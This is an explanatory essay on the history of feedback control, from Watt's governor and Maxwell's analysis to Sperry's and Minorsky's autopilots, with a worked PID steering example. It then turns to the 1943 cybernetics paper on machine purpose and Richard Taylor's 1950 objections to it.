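# Cybernetics and the difference between feedback control systems and intelligent agents

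## How feedback control works, and the autopilots built before 1940

Cybernetics is the science of feedback and control in machines and living things. It took shape in the 1940s, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. The word comes from Greek and, as the book chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* explains, means roughly "steersmanship". By the 1940s, engineers had spent decades building torpedoes, ships and aircraft that held a course by correcting their own errors. In 1943 Wiener and two colleagues argued that such machines have purposes. Engineers, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have since disagreed about whether that is right, and whether such a machine is an agent or needs intelligence to do its work.

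An autopilot and a helmsman can both hold a ship on a heading. Explanations of what the helmsman has that the autopilot lacks tend to conflate purpose, agency and intelligence. A system has a purpose, in the thinnest sense, if its behaviour may be interpreted as directed to a goal. It is an agent if it acts for goals, though definitions of agency differ over what more this requires. It is intelligent if it can solve new problems by learning, reasoning or planning. A machine might have one of these properties without the others, so deciding which ones an autopilot has requires knowing how it works.

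### The feedback loop

A heater on a timer runs for an hour every morning whatever the weather, so on a mild day it keeps running even after the room gets too hot. This is open-loop control, in which the machine receives no information about the results of its actions.

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and compares it with the chosen temperature, called the setpoint. The difference is the error. The controller turns the error into a corrective action, switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The heater changes the temperature, and the new reading determines the next action, which closes the loop. Engineers call this negative feedback because each action reduces the error. In positive feedback the action enlarges the error, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a growing howl. Negative feedback is much older than the theory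 of it. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1624 letter about the inventor Cornelis Drebbel, who claimed to have a furnace that would keep its fire at any chosen heat.

A closed loop is useful because it can correct an error without any information about the cause. A thermostat detects only a low temperature, whether the cause is an open window or a hard frost, and the same response corrects both. However, the loop can act only once there is an error.

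James Watt's governor of 1788, which held a steam engine at a steady speed, did all this without electricity or a dial. The engine turned a vertical shaft, and two metal balls hung from the shaft on hinged arms. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and, through a linkage, partly closed the steam valve. When a heavier load slowed the engine, the balls sank and the valve opened. The setpoint and the calculation of the error were implicit in the weight of the balls and the geometry of the linkage, with no separate component for either.

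In *On Governors*, a paper the Royal Society heard in March 1868, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained the faults of governors, including a lasting error in speed. In Watt's design, the position of the valve depends directly on the engine's speed. If the load drops for good, the valve has to stay a little further closed, and the balls will hold it there only if the engine keeps running a little too fast. Maxwell's formula for the final speed is V + (P − R)/F, where V is the intended speed, P the driving power, R the resistance and F the strength of the correction. A larger F shrinks the error but never removes it. Maxwell agreed with the engineer C. W. Siemens that such devices should be called moderators. In a true governor, the speed error drives a separate moving piece, which keeps tightening a brake while the engine is too fast and loosens it while the engine is too slow. The piece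 can stop only when the speed is exactly right. In modern terms, it integrates the error, or adds it up over time.

The other fault was instability. Maxwell showed that a disturbance can grow or die away, either steadily or in oscillations, and that a good governor permits only disturbances that die away. When Fleeming Jenkin's governor was adjusted to correct more and more rapidly, it eventually broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell traced the dancing to the roots of a cubic equation. The governor would settle only if the friction on its moving piece was large enough relative to the strength of the brake that the piece operated, and one remedy was to hang a weight in thick liquid. He could not find the complete conditions for stability for equations beyond the third degree. Edward Routh in England and Adolf Hurwitz in Switzerland found them independently towards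 the end of the century, according to Bissell's history of automatic control.

### Gyroscopes and the first autopilots

By then, ships already had half of an automatic steering system, the steering engine, which had moved rudders since the 1860s. It was a servomechanism, a machine that controls position or motion by negative feedback, and it turned the rudder to the angle set at the wheel. According to *Ships and Aerospace*, a set of lecture slides by the control engineer Karl Johan Åström, a helmsman could apply 30 to 40 newtons at the wheel and move a rudder whose load reached 100,000 newtons.

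Automatic steering still lacked a reliable sensor. A mechanism that drew its signal from a compass needle tended to disturb the needle, which was also unreliable on a steel ship. Hunsaker's memoir *Elmer Ambrose Sperry* (1954) reports that turning a battleship's gun turrets could shift the needle by as much as twenty-five degrees. Sperry was the American inventor who did most to solve the problem. His gyrocompass used an electrically driven spinning wheel that responds to the earth's rotation and points to true north, and a small motor that kept the rest of the instrument in line with the wheel. It went to sea on the battleship *Delaware* in 1911.

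Aircraft got their autopilot first, at least in public. On 18 June 1914 Sperry's son Lawrence demonstrated it in a Curtiss flying boat before the judges of an aircraft safety competition on the Seine near Paris. HistoryNet describes three passes. On the first, Sperry held both arms in the air. On the second, his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed about seven feet out along a wing, and the aircraft banked briefly under his weight before righting itself. On the third, both men were out on the wings and the pilot's seat was empty. *Control of the Air* (1914), a press cable printed a week later in New Zealand's Stratford Evening Post, reports the raised arms and the walk on the wings, at sixty miles an hour, but does not mention the empty seat. The jury gave Sperry 50,000 francs.

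The device used a feedback loop for each kind of motion it controlled. A spinning gyroscope keeps its orientation in space while the aircraft tilts around it, so the angle between the two gives the error. Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* explains that when the aircraft rolled or pitched away from the reference, servomotors moved the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft) or the elevators (which raise and lower its nose) until it was level again. One excited writer of the time declared that the human factor in flying could now be eliminated. The French air force tried the device during the war and found that it was heavy and hindered the sudden manoeuvres that kept combat pilots alive.

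The idea took almost twenty years to become ordinary equipment. In 1933 Wiley Post flew round the world alone in under eight days with a prototype of the Sperry company's A-2 autopilot, which flew the aircraft while he navigated or dozed. Airliners began to carry it the next year. According to Invention & Technology, it was still not accurate enough to hold a course for hours and was useful mainly for giving the pilot a break of ten or fifteen minutes.

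### Minorsky and the helmsman's intuition

A large ship is hard to steer automatically because it keeps turning long after the rudder has stopped pushing it. A good helmsman eases the rudder before the ship reaches its heading, then puts it over the other way to stop the swing, which sailors call meeting her. Seamen still learn to do this. In a maritime academy's assessment sheet, *RFPNW 1K*, the cadet must repeat the order, note the heading at that moment, apply counter-rudder at once to stop the swing, and then steer the noted heading.

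People who knew ships doubted that any device could do this, since it seemed to take intuition. Nicolas Minorsky responded in *Automatic steering device*, a patent he filed in 1918, soon after emigrating from Russia, and received in 1922. He wrote that people had once said the same of steam engines, when it seemed that only a boy at the valve could time the steam. He explained the helmsman's intuition in terms of three quantities that describe how a ship is swinging at any moment: how far it is off course, how fast that angle is changing, and whether the change is speeding up or slowing down. The compass gives the helmsman the first. He can judge the second, the yaw rate, to some extent by watching a landmark move across the bow, if there is no mist or smoke. The third, the angular acceleration, "entirely escapes" his notice. Minorsky held that this acceleration was what sailors vaguely called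 a tendency to yaw, and that the helmsman was guessing at it.

On this account, the machine can have a sense that the helmsman lacks. Minorsky had some evidence for this. In 1916 he had measured, for the Russian navy, how slow a rotation the human eye can detect, to compare it with his gyroscopic instrument, the gyrometer. His patent joined the gyrometer to a compass. He wrote that with the compass alone, the rudder would always act too late and the ship would zigzag across her course.

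Minorsky worked out the mathematics in a 1922 paper, which Bennett (1984) goes through in detail in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*. Minorsky first considered controllers that set the rudder's angle from the three measurements. He found that they damp out a passing disturbance well but leave the ship permanently off course in a steady wind. Maxwell's moderators had the same fault. Minorsky's remedy was to have the measurements set how fast the rudder turns instead of its angle. Any remaining deviation then keeps the rudder moving, so the ship can settle only when the deviation is gone.

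The US Navy let Minorsky try his equipment on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923. By Åström's figures the ship at first wandered about 6° from her course. A stronger yaw-rate signal cut that to 2°, and adding acceleration brought it down to a sixth of a degree. Popular accounts tend to present these trials as the first test of the three-term controller that engineers use today. Chemistry World's *Keeping everything under control* gives that impression. Bennett checked the circuit diagrams and found otherwise: the equipment on the *New Mexico* set the rudder's angle and had no integral term, despite Minorsky's own verdict that this type was impractical. (Minorsky himself described the trials differently in 1937.)

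The navy then removed the gear. One officer recalled that the crews were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering". Elmer Sperry's ship autopilot, nicknamed Metal Mike, was the commercial success, and more than 400 vessels were using it by 1932. Sperry had built a mechanism that followed the seaman's rule of meeting the helm. A director of his company called the method "an unscientific dodge" and admitted that he could not analyze it mathematically. Minorsky finally showed in 1937 that the method was a way of feeding back acceleration. A sailor quoted in Maritime Reporter (2014) remembered captains who kept seamen off the wheel because their ships burned less fuel on autopilot.

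A machine could evidently steer as well as an experienced helmsman even though its makers could not explain why it worked. Åström quotes Winfried Oppelt, who worked on German autopilots in the 1930s, recalling that nobody yet knew that all control problems "followed the same rules", so each field had developed its own philosophy of control.

### The three-term law, with numbers

The rule that engineers eventually settled on is the three-term or PID law, for proportional, integral and derivative. For a ship it reads:

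rudder = Kp × error + Ki × (error added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

The three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd, are fixed numbers that somebody has to choose. According to Chemistry World, the terms correspond to how far off course the ship is, for how long, and how sharply the course is changing. Minorsky's second scheme amounts to the same law, because a rudder whose speed depends on the error has an angle that depends on the error's running total. Industry developed three-term control separately. According to *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993), two American instrument companies brought out three-term controllers for industrial plant in 1939, and the derivative term went by trade names such as "pre-act".

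A small example shows what each term does. Take a light, quick vessel, with angles in degrees and time in seconds:

yaw acceleration = −0.1 × yaw rate + 0.04 × rudder − 0.12

The first term is the water's resistance, which by itself would reduce the ship's rate of turn by about a tenth every second. The second term is the push of the rudder. The last is a steady disturbance, such as a wind that always pushes the bow to the same side. Since 0.04 × 3 = 0.12, exactly 3° of rudder cancels the wind.

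With **proportional control alone and a gain of 1**, the controller gives one degree of rudder for each degree of error. The ship needs 3° of rudder to hold against the wind, and only a 3° error produces that much, so the heading settles 3° away from the setpoint.

The ship also swings badly. If someone moves the setpoint by 10° after the ship has settled, the bow turns and after about 16 seconds is 4.4° past the heading where it will finally rest, an overshoot of 44%. It then swings back about 2° too far the other way and continues to swing back and forth, completing a full swing every 32 seconds. The ship overshoots because the rudder keeps driving the turn until the bow reaches the resting heading. By then the ship is turning fast, and only the water's resistance and a slowly building opposite rudder act to stop it.

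Raising the gain reduces the lasting error but increases the overshoot. With a gain of 3, the error falls to 1° and the overshoot rises to 63%. A stronger proportional correction doesn't make the swings die away faster, because that rate depends only on the water's resistance relative to the ship's inertia, here the 0.1 in the first term. Minorsky used this to explain why steering by deviation alone had worked tolerably on small vessels but failed on large ones. As ships get larger, their resistance to turning grows more slowly than their inertia.

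While the setpoint stays fixed, the error changes only because the ship is turning, so a derivative term with a gain of 4.5 can subtract 4.5 times the yaw rate from the rudder angle. This changes the coefficient of yaw rate in the equation from −0.1 to −0.1 − 0.04 × 4.5 = −0.28. The ship behaves as though the water resisted turning nearly three times as strongly, and the overshoot drops to about 5%, less than half a degree on the 10° change.

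This resembles the helmsman's technique of meeting a turning ship. If the ship is turning at 1° per second, the rudder is already amidships when she still has 4.5° to go, and it then moves to the opposite side. These methods respond to a motion that has already begun, while it is still small. Minorsky was firm that they "do not actually anticipate the disturbing angular motion", although they appear to. The 3° error remains, because a ship that has settled has no yaw rate and the new term therefore contributes nothing.

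The integral term keeps changing until the error is zero. In the steady wind, it builds until it supplies all 3° of rudder, and the ship settles on the setpoint. With an integral gain of 0.05, this takes 60 degree-seconds of accumulated error, equivalent to being 3° off course for 20 seconds.

The danger is that the running total is a record of the past. When the ship reaches her heading, the total still contains all the error from the approach, and it goes on pushing her through to the other side. If the gain is too high, each swing stores up a larger push for the next. The limit comes from the equation for the ship's swings, a cubic of the same kind as Maxwell's:

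s³ + 0.28s² + 0.04s + 0.04Ki = 0

All swings die out only if 0.28 × 0.04 is greater than 0.04 × Ki, which means the integral gain Ki must be below 0.28. At exactly 0.28, the ship would weave from side to side forever, about once every 31 seconds. Removing the yaw-rate term lowers the limit to 0.1. That term adds damping, as Maxwell's thick liquid did, and more damping lets the system tolerate more integral action.

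Even a safe integral gain makes the ship overshoot at least a little every time it changes course in the same wind. The integral term must end at the same 3° of rudder at which it began, so error on the far side of the new heading must cancel all the error that the term collects on the way there.

### What the controller cannot do

With well-chosen gains, this controller will hold a heading through wind and waves for as long as it has power, but it cannot choose the heading. The setpoint is a given number in the control law, and in the machines of the period a person supplied it. According to an advertisement in Marine Review (1926), the ship's wheel became the "Course Changer" when Sperry's Gyro-Pilot was steering. For aircraft, Elmer Sperry (1922), in *Automatic Pilot for Aeroplanes*, patented a system in which the pilot moved a handle to climb or bank, which cut out the gyroscope. When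 he released the handle, the gyroscope resumed control and held the aircraft in the attitude he had left it in.

The helmsman does not choose the heading either, because an officer orders it. But a helmsman who sees a reef ahead can call out or refuse the order, whereas the autopilot's law contains only a heading and an error. If the error is zero, the autopilot holds its course toward the reef just as it would in open sea. Lawrence Sperry's trials came close to showing this. According to HistoryNet, Patrick Bellinger, the naval officer who flew with him, used to grab the controls whenever the stabiliser seemed slow. On one flight he made himself wait, and the aircraft flew at full speed into the water off San Diego. The device had gyroscopes and an airspeed gauge, but apparently nothing that measured height.

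The controller also cannot steer if its rudder is wired backwards. In the worked example, the 0.04 becomes −0.04. An error to port now produces a rudder angle that pushes the bow further to port, and the larger error then produces more rudder, so the feedback is positive instead of negative. With the proportional and yaw-rate terms set as above, the error soon doubles about every three seconds, until the rudder reaches its stops. Minorsky designed his device to cease normal operation once the deviation passed a preset angle, in case the ship no longer answered her helm. This is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves the ship unsteered. A human helmsman who turned the wheel to the right and saw the bow go left would probably try turning it the other way. The three-term law cannot do this because it has no step at which the result of one correction could change the sign of the next.

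## The 1943 argument that some machines have purposes

### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject of purpose through work on anti-aircraft guns. By 1940 aircraft flew so fast that a gunner who aimed straight at one would miss, because a shell could take twenty seconds to arrive. The gunner had to aim at where the aircraft would be by then. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who joined him that winter, tried to build a device that would calculate this position from the aircraft's recent path.

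The simplest way to predict an aircraft's path is to extend its present course in a straight line. A pilot under fire will probably swerve, but Wiener explained in *Cybernetics* (1948) that his options are limited. Too sharp a turn would make him black out or break up the aircraft, the control surfaces take time to have an effect, and a man under strain tends to do what he was trained to do. His past movements therefore help somewhat in predicting his next ones.

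Wiener's first designs predicted smooth curves well but overshot enormously when the aircraft changed direction. Less sensitive designs were steadier and predicted worse. He realised that the best compromise depended on the statistics of real flight paths, so he measured how an aircraft's movements at one moment correlated with its movements some seconds later. From these correlations he calculated the weights that would make the average squared error as small as possible. The version he tested on real flights had this form:

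predicted position 20 seconds ahead = y₀ × position now + y₁ × position 1 second ago + … + y₁₀ × position 10 seconds ago

The main alternative, the memory-point method, extended a straight line through two positions. To predict the same 20 seconds ahead, it took three times the present position minus twice the position ten seconds earlier.

Bigelow built a laboratory rig to supply test data. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator chased it with a second spot. His control set the second spot's speed instead of its position and was deliberately made to feel misleading to his hand. Nobody could follow the light accurately, and the wobbling tracks were somewhat like an aircraft's. Using weights drawn from earlier runs, the apparatus predicted new runs quite well. The historian Peter Galison says in Najafi and Galison's interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003) that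 the officials who saw it found even a few seconds of prediction uncanny, as though the machine had anticipated a person's intentions.

Real aircraft were harder to predict. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) compared his method with the memory-point method on two flights recorded at Camp Davis in North Carolina, counting a prediction as a hit if it fell within 40 yards. His method scored 43 hits to the memory-point method's 41 on the flight that had supplied the weights, but 48 to 53 on the other. A revised version, reported in January 1943, scored 72 hits over both flights against 77. Wiener concluded that his method brought no practical improvement, chiefly because an aircraft had too much opportunity to change its flight pattern while the shell was in the air.

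The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* offers a different explanation for the outcome, which is that the army could not wait for Wiener's hardware and chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories. That may be true, but by Wiener's own figures the army would have gained little by waiting.

### Purpose tremor

The work had also forced Wiener and Bigelow to think about people. A gunner usually pointed the gun and a pilot flew the target, so a mathematical description of the whole system had to include both men. Wiener and Bigelow came to believe that voluntary movement depends on negative feedback. Someone who picks up a pencil does not know which muscles to contract. He decides to pick it up, and his nervous system keeps reducing the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up.

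Controlling a movement requires continuous feedback on its progress. Syphilis of the nervous system can destroy the sense of where one's limbs are, and patients who have lost this sense cannot perform the movement unless sight or some other sense takes its place. Engineers also knew that a feedback loop can fail in the opposite way, by correcting too strongly and starting to oscillate, as Jenkin's governor did. If the body also uses feedback, some patients should have the same fault.

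Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether there was a condition in which a patient who tried to pick up a pencil would overshoot and go into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor, and it often followed injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Wiener and Bigelow had asked about the symptom before they knew it existed, which makes it better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards.

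The three men described such a patient in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). At rest he shows no obvious disturbance. When he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They compared him with a machine built to hit a moving light. If its feedback is insufficiently damped, the machine overshoots, receives a stronger signal from the other side, and overshoots further until it misses. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that the cerebellum's main function was to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

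Modern experiments support part of this. Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, asked 17 people with cerebellar damage and 18 without it to follow an unpredictable target in virtual reality while a computer jittered the cursor. The same form of feedback law fitted both groups, but the patients' corrections came after 144 milliseconds instead of 123 and were about a quarter weaker. In simulations, giving the patients corrections of normal strength made their tracking slightly worse. The patients' corrections were evidently not too strong in absolute terms, but delay lowers the strength at which a feedback loop starts to oscillate, and Wiener had named delay as one of the conditions for the fault.

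The 1943 paper's comparison of cerebellar tremor to an oscillating machine has lasted better than the function it proposed for the cerebellum. The leading hypothesis now, according to Cao and colleagues, is that the cerebellum predicts movements using internal models of the body and its surroundings. *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor* attributes the tremor, now usually called intention tremor, to a malfunction of such a model. *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged to improve* describes the tremor as a series of oscillating corrections and also suggests lost or faulty prediction as a cause.

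### The classification of behaviour

The paper appeared in January 1943, the month Wiener submitted his last report on the predictor. It is seven pages long and has no equations. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study objects "behavioristically", which meant looking at what goes into an object, what comes out, and how the two are related, while ignoring its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer could detect from outside. Since almost everything behaves in this sense, they divided behaviour into narrower and narrower classes.

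Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown object is passive. A soaring bird is also passive because the energy stays in the air around it, even though the bird controls its flight.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. The paper rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock is made for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can equally well fire at random, so attaining a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. The paper calls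 other machines, such as a torpedo that seeks its target, "intrinsically purposeful" and says that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for them.

A machine's intended use therefore does not determine whether its behaviour is purposeful under the 1943 definition. An autopilot with its rudder wired backwards drives the ship away from the heading it was built to hold, so holding that heading is its maker's purpose but does not describe the machine's behaviour.

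Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback, which here means that signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on. A snake's strike at a frog does not use feedback, because it is so fast that nerve impulses from the eye would probably arrive too late to alter it. A machine can likewise hit a lamp without being sensitive to light. This is awkward because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also states that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". The reason given is that signals from the goal are needed at some time, and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. This reply is less convincing for a machine that cannot detect light, since someone else has to aim it.

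Teleology, or explanation by goals, had a bad name because it seemed to require a cause later than its effect, as if a torpedo's explosion could make it turn beforehand. Feedback removes this difficulty because the torpedo turns in response to its present error, and everything about it can be deterministic. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" therefore used "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback and left aside questions about final causes.

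Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it covers only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. By this count, an anti-aircraft gunner's problem is also second-order. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order.

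How far an animal or machine can predict depends partly on its senses. The authors thought that a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information. Internal organisation also matters. They doubted that a rat or a dog could make third- or fourth-order predictions, and suggested that this capacity might be one of the things that separates humans from other mammals.

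A ship's autopilot is active in this scheme, because the steering engine supplies the power, and its behaviour is purposeful and teleological. It is harder to decide whether it is predictive. With the proportional and yaw-rate terms of the worked example, the rudder angle is exactly the error that the ship would have 4.5 seconds later if she kept turning at her present rate. This extrapolates a path, though only in a straight line. Minorsky's denial that his methods anticipated anything referred to disturbances that had not yet begun to turn the ship.

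### "May be interpreted" and "intrinsically purposeful"

The definition of purpose refers to an observer, who may or may not interpret a behaviour as directed to a goal. But calling a torpedo intrinsically purposeful sounds like a claim about the torpedo itself, however anyone interprets its behaviour. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges at least part of this problem, conceding that its definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but insists that the concept is useful and worth keeping.

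Their defence started from voluntary action. When we decide to drink a glass of water, we select a purpose and the movements follow automatically, so they held that the purpose is "a physiological fact", not an arbitrary interpretation. They pointed out that an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain does not reproduce a voluntary act because, they said, he triggers the output pathways but not a purpose. This is a reasonable argument about people, but it relies on what happens inside the person, which the behaviouristic method was supposed to leave out, and it gives no reason to think that anything similar happens in a torpedo.

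Feedback connects the two phrases better. An observer can move the target and see whether the torpedo turns to follow it, whereas a shell already fired will stay on its course. This test rules out many of the goals people might read into a machine's behaviour, and it requires no opinion about minds. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" said that tying teleology to feedback made it more precise, and I think this is the strongest part of its case.

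Identifying a machine's purpose still takes some interpretation, because the paper defines the error as the distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose". A thermostat's goal could be a warm room or a certain reading on its own sensor, and its ordinary behaviour fits both. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition was so broad that it excluded nothing.

### What the authors claimed for machines

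The 1943 paper argued that feedback machines have purposes, in a sense that also covers animals and people. This differs from the common summary of cybernetics as the study of machines that merely respond to their surroundings. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, observes that many now interpret the programme narrowly, as mainly about feedback control, which was central to it.

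Nothing in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* implies that a simple servomechanism is intelligent, and the paper uses neither the word "agency" nor the word "intelligence". Both appear in the Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*, which tells students that the predictor seemed to act purposefully, "as if it had agency", and describes cybernetics as a study of the machinery of agency and intelligence. That is a fair description of the later movement's ambitions. The 1943 paper predicts that a robot built with the technology of the day could move faster and more powerfully than the animal it imitated, but that its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". It treats an amoeba's pursuit of a stimulus as no less teleological than a cat's pursuit of a mouse. Its orders of prediction come closest to a scale of intelligence, and a machine can have a purpose without predicting anything.

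Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" erased the difference between machines, animals and humans. This is true of the paper's broad classes of behaviour. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that the same methods of study would suit both machines and organisms unless someone found a characteristic unique to one group, and they reported that such differences "have not appeared so far". They did think that machines and organisms worked differently inside. In their example, a television receiver builds an image with a single element that scans about 20 million times a second, whereas a human eye has some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side.

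### From the paper to *Cybernetics*

Wiener's 1948 book expanded the argument into a programme for a whole science. He and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics" partly in honour of Maxwell's paper on governors, since "governor" comes from the same Greek root, and partly because ships' steering engines were among the earliest and best-developed feedback mechanisms. In the book, Wiener focused less on defining purpose and more on messages. He wrote that a modern automaton has sense organs, effectors that act on the world, and the equivalent of a nervous system connecting them. He gave thermostats, gyrocompass steering, target-seeking missiles and high-speed computers as examples. Some could also store information or change their own rules of operation based on past data, which he thought was "not unlike the process of learning".

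The book also examined why a machine with negative feedback may still fail to reach its goal. One example, which Wiener took from the engineer L. A. MacColl, was a ship steered by gyrocompass. Suppose that the error in heading sets how fast the rudder turns. For the light vessel of the worked example, the equation for the ship's swings is then

s³ + 0.1s² + 0.04K = 0

where K is the rudder's speed, in degrees per second, for each degree of error. Because the equation has no term in s, no positive value of K will make all the swings die away. (Minorsky's version of this scheme could work because it also used the yaw rate and the acceleration.) The usual remedy was a second feedback loop, which compares the rudder's own angle with the error in heading and turns the rudder only while the two differ. The equation becomes

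s³ + (K + 0.1)s² + 0.1Ks + 0.04K = 0

and the ship settles whenever K is greater than 0.3. Wiener argued that the body also needs more than one loop. The feedback that guides a hand to a glass depends on others that maintain posture and muscle tone. He thought that cerebellar injury upset the voluntary loop, since the tremor appears only when the patient tries to do something.

Another of his examples goes beyond what a three-term controller can do. A driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a serious skid, to feel how the car responds, and then adjusts his steering. Wiener proposed that engineers could copy this by adding a weak, rapid test signal to a machine's input and using the response to adjust the controller. In principle, such a controller could detect that its rudder was wired backwards, because the response to the test signal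 would be reversed.

Some of the machines Wiener described merely react. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) gave the example of the automatic doors at Pennsylvania Station in New York, which opened when a passenger interrupted a beam of light. The doors had a sense organ, unlike the dancing figures on a music box, whose clockwork fixes every movement in advance. But his description includes no check on whether the doors had opened. He contrasted them with a lift, whose outer door should be released only if the lift is actually there. If the release depended only on the order sent to the lift, a passenger might step into an empty shaft. Wiener called this second kind of control "feedback".

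A thermostat is reactive too, since it acts only once there is an error. The 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies such behaviour as non-predictive, like the amoeba's, but still purposeful.

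## The objection that machines serve purposes without having them

Critics of the 1943 paper argued that it confuses having a purpose with serving one. A thermostat serves the people who want a warm room, much as a hammer serves a carpenter, and a hammer's usefulness is no reason to think it wants to drive nails.

The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science carried three papers on the question: a criticism by Richard Taylor of Brown University, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

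### Taylor's torpedo on a rope

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) called the 1943 paper "highly original and provocative" but questioned its definition of behaviour. If behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, he noted, then a motionless object such as a statue behaves whenever the things around it move. This is correct but does little to weaken the 1943 scheme, because behaviour is only its widest class. The next step excludes the statue by requiring an object to supply the energy for what it does.

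Taylor's more important objection concerns goals. In the 1943 paper, a goal is a final condition of "correlation" with something else. Taylor pointed out that the word appears only once in the paper, without a definition, and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, nearly any stopping place counts as a goal. A clock runs on the energy of its own spring, and when the spring runs down, the hands stop in a definite relation to the numerals. Yet the 1943 paper had used the clock as an example of a machine with no final condition.

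The ship of the worked example raises a similar difficulty. Under proportional control in a steady wind, she settles 3° away from her setpoint and stays there. If her goal is the final condition she reaches, then her goal is to be 3° off course. Anyone who wants to say that she is trying to hold the setpoint has to look inside the controller, or ask the person who set it. (A patient observer could also watch her in many different winds and find the heading around which the errors balance, but that is an inference about the machine and no longer a condition that it reaches.)

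One of Taylor's counterexamples was a torpedo that a ship tows by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. As Malapi-Nelson (2015) summarises it in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, the torpedo will eventually hit the ship, and the rope will correct disturbances on the way, so by the cyberneticists' standard the torpedo should be a teleological machine.

The example has more to it than mockery. When the torpedo swings off the line to the ship, the taut rope pulls its nose back, and for small angles the turning force is proportional to the angle. Proportional control does the same thing with a rudder. With a gain of 1 and no wind, the ship of the worked example obeys

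yaw acceleration = −0.1 × yaw rate − 0.04 × deviation

For small swings, a weight hanging from a wire about 245 metres long, with the right amount of drag, obeys the same equation as the autopilot if the deviation is the wire's angle from the vertical. Both complete a swing about every 32 seconds and come to rest at zero deviation. Someone who had only a record of the angles could not tell the autopilot from the pendulum.

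The 1943 scheme can still exclude the pendulum and the torpedo by their source of energy. Gravity moves the pendulum and the ship hauls the torpedo, so both are passive, and passive behaviour cannot be purposeful. Taylor could have repaired the example by giving the torpedo an engine and keeping the rope just tight enough to turn its nose. A defender of the definition would then have to accept that this torpedo is purposeful and treat the rope as a crude sensor. That is tolerable, though it means that very simple machines can count as purposeful.

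Malapi-Nelson thinks that Rosenblueth and Wiener's strongest reply to Taylor was that he still relied on a Newtonian idea of physics, while causes in complex systems act non-linearly. It is hard to see how this helps them, because feedback needs a loop, and that loop can follow Newtonian physics. Maxwell analysed governors with ordinary Newtonian mechanics, and every equation in the worked example is linear.

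### The car that follows a man

The reply also contained a better argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. In it, a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. Either way, the car swerves left when the man dodges left. If the swerve is good evidence of purpose when a human is driving, it seems arbitrary to reject it when a machine is.

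The example is persuasive partly because its wording stipulates the purpose in question. Taylor had already suggested that people find goals in lifeless things by tacitly bringing in human ones, and the guided car is a likely case. Somebody built it, pointed it at the man and let it go, so readers who feel sure that the car is out to kill may be thinking of that person's purpose.

The two cars also behave alike only over a limited range of events. A driver who recognised the man as his brother would probably brake. A driver whose engine failed might get out and continue on foot. The guided car would not respond to either event unless its builder had provided for it. Rosenblueth and Wiener could admit this without giving up their conclusion. It shows that the driver has many purposes and many ways of pursuing them, but the guided car could still have one purpose.

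In his rejoinder, Taylor conceded that Rosenblueth and Wiener had been right to rebuke him for attacking their account of purpose without offering his own. He defined purpose in terms of desire and belief: someone acts purposefully if he wants something that has not yet happened, believes that a certain course of action will bring it about, and takes that course for this reason. This account handles a case that is difficult for behaviourists. Suppose one driver means to hit a man and another means only to frighten him and brake at the last moment. If both cars get a puncture halfway down the road, the two drivers have behaved identically but with different purposes. A behaviourist can correctly say that they would have behaved differently without the punctures, but the natural explanation of that difference is what each driver wanted.

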